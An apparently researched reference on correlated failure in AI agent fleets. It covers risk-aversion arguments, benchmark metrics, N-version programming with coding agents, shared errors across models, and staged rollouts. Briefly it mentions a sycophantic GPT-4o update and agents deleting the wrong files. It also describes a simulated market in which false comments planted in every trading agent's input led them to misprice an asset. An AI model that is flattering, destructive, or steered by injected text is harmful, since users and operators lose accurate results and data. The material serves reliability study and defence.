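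By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 accident-free years at comparable sites to show from records alone that a risk is below this limit. Operators therefore have to estimate the frequency from models of how accidents happen, as would operators of AI agents.

Whether the limit for 50 deaths gives extra weight to larger accidents depends on how a regulator extends it to other sizes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, assumes that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. This puts the limit for 500 deaths at one in 50,000 a year. A catastrophe-averse regulator would set a stricter limit, perhaps one in 500,000 a year. The guide says research had cast doubt on giving large accidents explicit extra weight, and it favours using the expected number of deaths.

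### The risk-neutral reply

On the risk-neutral view, each death counts the same, however many others happen with it. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

- **Risk A:** each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of dying.
- **Risk B:** there is a one in ten chance that everyone faces a one in 100 risk of dying.
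- **Risk C:** there is a one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

The pairwise correlation between deaths is zero for A, about 0.009 for B and 1 for C. A risk-neutral government would pay the same to remove any of them. A government that paid ten times as much to remove C could have removed ten risks like A with the same money, saving ten lives on average instead of one.

This argument is strong if the number of deaths is the only difference, so it requires the government to count bereavement, lost services and bankrupt businesses separately. In cost-benefit analysis, which values safety by what people would pay for it, neutrality also requires that those at risk care only about their own chance of survival. Linnerooth-Buyer doubts that they do. People may object to one coin toss deciding the fate of a whole group when none of them has control over it. She thinks this objection may be more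 ethically acceptable than an aversion to large numbers of deaths, which seems to imply that a life is worth more when others are lost with it.

Rejecting neutrality also has a drawback. Rheinberger and Treich show that several standard methods of adding up people's welfare ignore whether deaths cluster. Under methods that take clustering into account, whether a policy is worthwhile can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect, which many scholars find hard to accept.

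Risk neutrality is hardest to defend when the disaster is very large. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain death of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first risk, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is mostly a claim about further damage, since the survivors would have lost most of the people who ran their hospitals, farms and government. A risk-neutral person could agree with Sunstein if that damage caused enough additional deaths.

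### Disasters that prompt correction

A mass failure may also be less harmful in the long run if it makes people fix the cause. Bales acknowledges that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. Steady harm can be easier to ignore. Linnerooth-Buyer cites an old estimate that asbestos exposure would kill as many as 67,000 US workers a year, more than died on the roads, though no single day's deaths would have looked like a disaster.

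Suppose two faults would each cause ten failures a day on average if nobody fixed them. One causes about ten every day, and people tolerate it for ten years, so it causes about 36,500 in total. The other would cause 5,000 at once about every 500 days, but the developer fixes it after the first time. The second fault therefore does less than a seventh as much damage as the first.

A sudden disaster can be better than the same harm spread over time only if people survive it, find its cause and fix it, and would probably not have fixed the steady problem. With AI agents, they may have fixed the steady problem anyway, because ten failures a day give an attentive developer plenty of cases to study. Still, more visible failures may get fixed faster. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, while Anthropic's less visible routing bug lasted for weeks, although that bug was also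 harder to diagnose.

Public alarm can also lead governments to overcorrect. Sunstein argues that rich countries spend too much on preventing rare disasters because people overestimate the probability of events they dread and politicians respond to their fears.

### Harms that accumulate

Gradual harm can end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the latter, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her illustration, set in 2040, combines AI manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations, each of which makes the others harder to contain.

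If the response team clears ten incidents a day and eleven arrive, the backlog grows by one a day. After a year, 365 incidents are waiting, as many as in the one-day disaster, and the backlog is still growing. If nine arrive each day, the team can keep up indefinitely. The accumulation argument therefore holds only if damage arrives faster than people repair it and the unrepaired damage causes a collapse once it passes some threshold.

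Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. Most of its harms come from deliberate misuse or from social and economic change, so it is only indirect evidence about reckless agents. The argument applies more directly to agents whose mistakes nobody notices, because those mistakes don't get repaired.

Suppose agents corrupt 0.1% of a company's records each month, and the company keeps its backups for one year. After five years, nearly 6% of the records are wrong. For about four-fifths of those, every remaining backup contains the same error. If the agents had corrupted all of them on one day, somebody would probably have noticed while a good copy still existed.

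## Which reliability figures hide correlated failure, and which reveal it?

Suppose two companies each run 2,000 agents for 100 days, and every agent does one task a day. Each company records 200 failures in 200,000 tasks, a success rate of 99.9%. At the first company, the failures are scattered: 13 days have none, 27 have one, 27 have two, 19 have three, nine have four, four have five and one has six. At the second, they are clustered, with one failure on each of 99 days and 101 on the remaining day.

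Most of the usual figures are the same for both logs. The error rate is 0.1%, the average is two failures a day, and the mean time between failures is half a day. Uptime, the share of time that a service is running, could be 100% at both companies, because an agent can delete the wrong files while the service keeps running. The median makes the clustered log look better, with one failure a day instead of two.

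### Pass@k and pass^k

Two common benchmark figures use repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in five runs, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

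The gap between pass@10 and pass^10 depends on whether the agent keeps failing the same tasks. If an agent with 90% average success fails the same tenth of the tasks every time, both scores are 90%. If each attempt at any task instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is about 35%. So for a given average, a narrow gap means the failures are concentrated on the same tasks.

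*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs (pass@10) on about 78% of tasks and in all ten (pass^10) on about 36%. The paper presents this gap as a sign of unreliability, which it is for a user who needs the agent to work every time. But the gap would be far wider if every run of every task had the same chance of success. At 58%, the agent's average success in another test, pass@10 would be over 99.9% and pass^10 would be 0.4%. Instead, all ten runs failed on about 22% of the tasks.

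Their three-run tests point the same way:

| Model | Average success | All three runs succeeded | Same, if every run had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The last column raises the success rate to the power k, a shortcut that also appears in the web tutorial *Pass@k vs Pass^k*. This works for a single task, or if all tasks are equally hard. Applied to a whole benchmark, it ignores the clustering of failures that an operator needs to know about.

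*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for the steps in one agent's work. When failures tend to occur together, a process that any single failure can ruin succeeds more often, while a system with backups that fails only if they all fail succeeds less often. Pass^k measures the first kind of success. If an agent's pass^2 rises while its average success rate stays the same, its copies must be failing together more often.

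### Twelve metrics for one agent

Rabanser and colleagues, whose paper on agent reliability came up at the start of this reference, set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
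| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults; after changes in data formats; after rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success; whether it separates successes from failures; a score combining both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark five times. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

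The dimensions of reliability also changed at different rates. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail. Most models coped well with broken tools, while some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of agent software, and another setup might produce a different ranking.

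The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging it with the rest could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The separate safety score is still an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an online summary of one model's results, GPT-5.5 broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. A hundred violations spread over a hundred days would give the same score as a hundred in one minute. None of the twelve metrics measures timing, because they describe one agent at a time.

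### Why a more consistent agent can be worse for a fleet

The outcome-consistency metric contains information about joint failure, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent succeeds. The score is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the probability that a run of a given task succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

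Let m be the average accuracy. Ignoring the sampling error from using only a few runs, the score follows from three steps:

1. (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).
2. The mean of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) minus the variance of p.
3. The variance of p is ICC × m(1 − m), by the definition of the intraclass correlation.

Putting these together,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4m(1 − m)(1 − ICC).

At a fixed accuracy, consistency can therefore rise only if the ICC rises, which means copies given the same task fail together more often.

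Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. One always fails the same fifth of tasks, so its consistency is 1. The other has a one in five chance of failing any task, so its consistency is 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues call the consistent kind "far more manageable", and for a single user they are right, because one test run per task is enough to find its weak spots. But if 1,000 copies of the consistent agent receive the same unfamiliar task, there is a one in five chance that they all fail. With the inconsistent agent, about 200 of the 1,000 copies fail on any task, and practically never more than 270.

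Consistency also doesn't measure how well an agent performs. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 12.9%, ties with three of the four most accurate for the highest outcome consistency.

In the same table, one agent is 30.8% accurate with a consistency of 0.73, and another is 33.2% accurate with a consistency of 0.58. Measuring consistency from only five runs per task somewhat overstates it, and replacing the 4 in the formula with 3.2 corrects for this on average. With that correction, the ICCs are about 0.60 and 0.41. When one copy of the more consistent agent fails a task, a second copy also fails it about 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the other agent.

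Consistency alone can mislead when accuracy differs. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.83, while the older GPT-5.2 had 60.3% and 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 is more consistent, but its estimated ICC is slightly lower (0.67 versus 0.73). With only 26 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. Consistency figures from before mid-2026 need more care because the original formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

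### Measures that expose clustering

Several simple calculations separate the two companies' logs:

| Figure | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Variance-to-mean ratio of daily failures | 0.93 | 49.5 |
| Observed over expected joint failures | 0.97 | 25 |
| Worst day | 6 | 101 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of days | 5.2 | 21 |

**The variance-to-mean ratio** is the variance of the number of failures per period divided by its mean. If failures are rare and independent, the ratio should be close to 1, and over 100 days it would usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3. For a fleet of N instances with pairwise correlation ρ, the ratio is approximately 1 + (N − 1) × ρ, which is the fleet's size divided by its effective number of independent instances. With a ρ of only 0.024, the 2,000 agents in the clustered log are therefore equivalent to about 40 independent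 ones.

A changing workload can also raise this ratio, even when failures are independent. If the company expects one failure on half its days and three on the other half, the ratio is about 1.5. The operator should therefore record how many tasks ran each day as well as how many failed.

**Observed over expected joint failures** compares the number of pairs of agents that failed on the same day with the number expected by chance:

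observed pairs / [N(N − 1)/2 × days × (failure rate)²].

Chance predicts about 200 pairs in each log. The scattered log has 193 and the clustered log has 5,050.

The ratio of observed joint failures to those expected under independence does not automatically grow with the fleet, as the variance-to-mean ratio does, so it is better for comparing fleets of different sizes. But its maximum depends on the failure rate. For agents that fail 0.1% of the time, it can reach 1,000. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The ratio is only 2.5, but that is close to its maximum, because the two could not fail together more often than the better agent failed at all. One agent appears to have handed its work to the other in this setup,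 so some of the joint failures may be contagion.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adjusts for task difficulty by giving more weight to joint failures on easy tasks, because two models that both fail an easy task are more likely to share a specific flaw. This makes sense for detecting hidden similarities between models. An operator who wants to know how many databases might be lost in one day should leave the adjustment out, because the operator needs to count hard situations in which every copy fails.

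Counting how often pairs fail together is also not enough to predict how often the whole group will fail together. Chen's Gaussian model underestimated how often all 67 language models failed together. The statistical models Chen tried with tail dependence also underestimated this, so the Gaussian model's lack of tail dependence may not fully explain its error. It is safest to count large joint failures directly.

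The number of failures in the worst period is the simplest figure that reveals correlated failure. It requires no statistical model, but it rests on a single event and tends to grow as the log gets longer. It also depends on how the log is divided into periods. If a cluster of failures began shortly before midnight, a daily log might show 50 failures on one day and 51 on the next. A rolling window avoids this split, and its length should reflect how quickly people can repair the damage.

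**Expected shortfall** averages over several bad periods. The worst 5% of 100 days is five days, so the clustered log gives (101 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 21 failures a day. By contrast, the 95th percentile of daily failures is four in the scattered log and one in the clustered log, which makes the clustered fleet look safer. If the log includes costs, the same calculation as for expected shortfall gives the average loss on the worst days.

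### An experiment in which the average barely moved

Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested whether a shared bad input could make AI systems fail together without much change in their average performance. Zinner gave eight systems, each a particular model from a particular provider, tasks that contained a deliberate error. The tasks covered arithmetic, constraints, information extraction and tool calling. In one condition all eight systems received the same error, and in the other each received one drawn independently from the same pool.

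The systems had to notice the error, identify it and supply the correct replacement in a set format. The results cover 1,677 groups of tasks:

| Failure to repair the error | Independent errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the eight systems | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| At least four of the eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| All eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

The average rose by 0.7 percentage points, and its 95% interval includes zero. The number of tasks on which all eight systems failed rose from 77 to 117, an increase of 2.4 percentage points with an interval from 0.95 to 3.8. The share on which at least four failed fell slightly, so a company that tracked only that figure would have missed the increase in tasks that all eight failed.

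Much of the clustering was present even when the errors were independent. If eight systems with an average failure rate of 59.2% failed independently, all eight would fail together at most 1.5% of the time, but the observed rate was 4.6%. Some tasks were presumably hard for every system, and the shared error added to the clustering.

The study's main measure, dependence inflation, divides the variance in the share of systems that fail by the variance expected if they failed independently. It is closely related to the variance-to-mean ratio. Giving every system the same error raised dependence inflation by 13%, with an interval from 6% to 20%.

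However, the study did not meet its own rule for a confirmed result. Its analysis weighted the tasks differently from the published plan. Zinner also skipped a check that was due before data collection, and the study failed it when he applied it afterwards. The confirmatory analysis did not include the comparison of average and all-eight failures. The study therefore provides suggestive evidence, from artificial tasks, of an effect that is plausible on other grounds. Its failure rates do not measure harm, because a system could fail the strict format test and still give the right final answer.

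### What to log, and who has the data

Each measure needs different records, and different organisations are likely to hold them:

| Measure | What someone must record | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k, pass^k, outcome consistency | Results of repeated runs of the same task | Anyone who can test the agent |
| Variance-to-mean ratio | Failures and total tasks in each period | Each operator, for its own agents |
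| Observed over expected joint failures | The time and instance of each failure, plus failure rates | Operators; the model provider for activity across customers |
| Worst period | When each failure began | Operators, after investigating |
| Expected shortfall in money | The cost of each failure, including delays | Affected businesses and their insurers |

The start time matters because people may discover a failure long after it begins. If a company took 50 days to find the 101 failures from its bad day and logged each on the day of discovery, the clustered failures would look scattered in the log.

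Operators also need to know what the failing agents had in common. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends recording the order of events, where each conversation starts and ends, and which groups of requests and services were involved, as far as privacy allows.

A cluster may go unnoticed because no single organisation sees enough of the failures. Suppose the 2,000 agents in the clustered log belonged to 200 companies with ten agents each. Each company would average one failure in 100 days. On the bad day about 80 companies would have a failure, most of them only one, and none would have reason to suspect a common cause. The model provider could see activity from all 200, but it often couldn't tell whether a customer had wanted a file deleted. If the companies pooled their daily counts of tasks and failures, they could calculate the variance-to-mean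 ratio and identify the worst day without sharing any conversations.

Even a perfect log covers only what has already happened. If the bad day came last, the first 99 days of the clustered log would show exactly one failure a day, and that fleet would look better on every measure in the table. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) recommends calculating expected shortfall only when there is a defensible distribution of losses. For any system with authority to act at scale, he also calls for at least one stress scenario, such as the failure of a shared component, even if no one can estimate its probability. He acknowledges that the method has not been tested empirically.

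When nobody knows how strongly two failures are related, Srivastava uses limits that hold for any degree of dependence. If two agents each fail on 0.1% of days, they fail together on 0% to 0.1% of days.

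## Do agents built on different models fail independently?

To guard against every agent making the same mistake, an operator could run half the fleet on one developer's model and half on another's. If the two models fail independently, a fault in one leaves half the fleet working, but if they have the same weaknesses, the second model adds very little protection. Software engineers tested the same question about separately written programs in the 1980s.

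### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same errors from every version. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs.

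The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs, eight programs failed. Students at different universities made some of the same errors, so having taken the same class can't explain the result.

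About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of those values. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Advocates of the method objected that more disciplined development would have prevented the shared faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. The reply also reports that a majority vote among three of Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million. That is far fewer than the average of about 700 for a single program, but if the programs had failed independently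 at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about one.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents, using 23 models in five agent products, and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

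The researchers also took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They conclude that running several agent-written versions is a useful way to improve reliability.

The details are less encouraging, because the published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. The likely cause is a single geometric error. Each program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent products.

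Voting does little to prevent failures from an error that common. A single program has an 18 in 48 (38%) chance of containing it, and 31% of three-program groups fail because at least two members contain it. About four-fifths of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times on its own.

For a fleet, the number of programs that fail on the same input matters more than the average failure rate. On each of those 419 inputs, at least 18 of 48 programs gave a wrong result, a larger share than the eight of 27 in the worst cases of 1986. But this was a single small task that researchers have written about for forty years, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

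### How much does voting gain?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at many more tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. They then calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what fraction of that improvement it actually delivered:

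| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A single program was completely correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been correct roughly 95% of the time.

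Changing the model helped more than changing the language or the prompt, and which models were combined also mattered a lot. A vote among five programs captured 69% of the possible gain when the models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But no combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which was right 98% of the time.

Joint failures were more common on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest size the problem allows. On these, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. This is worrying for fleets because an event that puts many agents in the same situation is likely to be unusual.

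Programs that fail on different inputs can have the same flaw. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on the same mistaken shortcut. A tester who compared only the patterns would overestimate how diverse the programs were.

### Shared mistakes and more capable models

Researchers can compare far more models with multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

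This measures whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. For destructive actions, it matters more whether both models fail at all, since a company is no better off if its two agents delete different tables instead of the same one.

Models can all fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. Apparently some questions mislead every model in the same way, while others are simply too hard.

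Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where an applicant's outcome depends on the combined decisions of many firms. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked at random. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the models may have been right to agree about them.

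Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but accuracy sometimes made a bigger difference. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 14 points more than an average pair. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by 5 points, a shared developer by 7 and a shared architecture by 8.

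A complication is that accurate models agree often just because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

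Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy. Ross and colleagues similarly found that, among the seven AI traders that illustrated the variance floor, the more capable a pair of models was, the more strongly the unexplained parts of their trades were correlated.

Sharing a provider made no significant difference in that study. But at most four of its 21 pairs of models could have shared a provider, so it could easily have missed an effect. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models, so their evidence on this point is much stronger.

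It is less clear whether greater capability makes joint failure worse. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that several weaker ones made. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so they can share a larger proportion of them and still fail together less often. The two large multiple-choice studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers today's best models.

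### Difficulty or family resemblance?

Two models could fail together because they have similar training, or because some questions are hard for any model. CAPA does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two unrelated models always answer the same half of the questions correctly and guess at random among four options on the rest. Each is right 62.5% of the time, and they agree on 62.5% of questions. Chance agreement is about 44%, so their CAPA is 0.33, although their only similarity is that they find the same questions hard.

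An August 2026 working paper suggests that this explains most of the agreement. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, used past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498. He then adjusted for difficulty with a statistical model used in exam design, which gives each question a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong from weak models:

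chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b))).

If a is 2 and b is 1, for example, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a residual for each model on each question. If two models share a hidden weakness, their residuals should be correlated. The median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero.

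This is good evidence against the simplest reading of a high CAPA. It is weaker evidence that the models have little in common, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results. If similar training gives every model the same weakness, the questions that expose it look difficult, and adjusting for difficulty removes its effect. The method can show that some pairs are more alike than others, but not whether all the models share a weakness that a differently trained model would avoid.

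The comparison also covers only about 4% of the possible pairs, since the others had too few results in common. Zinner tested ten models on 1,500 fresh questions and found a small dependence between their failures of 0.068 after adjusting for difficulty, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. Grouping the models by which ones failed together matched their developers no better than chance. Kim and colleagues did find a developer effect, but an effect of a few percentage points might not show up in such a grouping.

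Difficulty could account for much of the overall similarity between models without accounting for why similarity rises with capability. Zinner asked why similarity is high in the first place, whereas Goel and colleagues were trying to explain the rise. The two findings could therefore be compatible, even though Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder.

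### Why hard situations still matter

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is so misleading that every model has a 50% chance of doing something destructive, and no model fails in any other situation. Two unrelated models each fail 0.05% of the time, but when one fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing in the same situation. They therefore fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

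Adjusting for difficulty would correctly give a residual correlation of zero. But about half of the agents in that situation would still fail, whether they ran on one model or ten, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for separately written programs.

The cause of a shared failure matters mainly when choosing how to fix it. If two models share a quirk of training, an operator can look for a third model without it. If the situation would mislead any model, switching suppliers won't help, and the operator has to change the situation, for example by making a database report an outage instead of returning an empty result.

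### How much protection does a second model give?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often two models accept the same false statement, using 15 models from five families and reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the judgements, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

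Their formula for joint failure explains why. If two models have error rates p and q and their errors have correlation ρ, then

joint failure rate = pq + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)].

If two agents each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will err together 4% of the time. Lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both err from 9.8% to 8.2%, and a slightly less accurate second model could cancel that gain.

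When failures are rare, however, the first term almost disappears. If each model fails on one task in 1,000, the same reduction in ρ cuts joint failures from about 360 in a million tasks to 260. That is a worthwhile improvement, but independent models would fail together only once in a million tasks. The calculation assumes that a correlation measured on common errors applies to rare ones, which nobody has established.

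Testing cannot easily show whether agents built on different models fail independently. Two agents that each fail once in a million actions would, if independent, fail together once in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing that they fail together no more often than that would take about three trillion tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA likewise argued that, at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify the assumption that separate versions of redundant software fail independently.

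Shared errors are also easy to miss in daily use. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several agents check each other's work and all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, an operator can ask two models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the check misses the error.

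An operator who wants a second model could at least choose one that behaves differently. Tieman and Markou developed a way to do this from ordinary chat responses. It rests on file compression: if two responses have a similar structure, a compression program can store them together in less space than it would need for each separately. For responses x and y, with C the compressed size, the distance between them is

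[C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y).

If the two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. The method then removes the part of this distance that would remain after shuffling the bytes of each response, because that part reflects only length and the mix of characters.

Tieman and Markou measured how distant 38 models were from one another based on their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Groups of five models chosen to be as distant as possible gave 11.4 wrong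 answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

That gain is small, but collecting chat responses requires few resources and no examples of the failure an operator is worried about. The study did not test agents, so it is not yet known whether the measure predicts anything about them.

### The same false report for every trader

Ross and colleagues simulated a market to see how shared misinformation affects AI traders. The market had a single asset whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI agents, which received a slightly noisy signal of the true value, traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents' similar behaviour helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

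The researchers then added eight false comments to what every agent read in each round. All eight claimed that the signal was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. Each additional AI agent now made the market price less accurate. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of trades that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

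Each simulated market used only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would be safer. But the false comments misled all three models in the same direction, so a mixture of them would probably have failed too. The test was also severe, since the comments attacked the agents' best source of information and told them what to do instead.

Zinner's results suggest that some kinds of shared input cause more joint failures than others. Joint failures became about 4.3 times as common when he gave a group of models sharply conflicting instructions. When he gave current models the same mistaken evidence but left them a way to recover from it, joint failures were not clearly more common than when each model got a different mistake. That test used only 100 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

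## Can timing, variation and limits keep a fleet from failing all at once?

A second model may have the same weaknesses as the first, so an operator may also want measures that don't change the model. The operator can change when agents act, how each one is configured, and how much they may do in total. The best-known measure is a staged rollout, or canary release, in which the operator deploys a new version to growing fractions of the fleet and waits at each stage.

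### How large and how long a trial must be

Suppose a new version has a flaw that makes each instance fail at a rate of r per hour. If a fraction f of a fleet of N instances tries the new version for t hours, the trial covers f × N × t instance-hours, and the expected number of failures is r × f × N × t. If failures are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing at least one:

chance that the trial shows the flaw = 1 − exp(−r × f × N × t).

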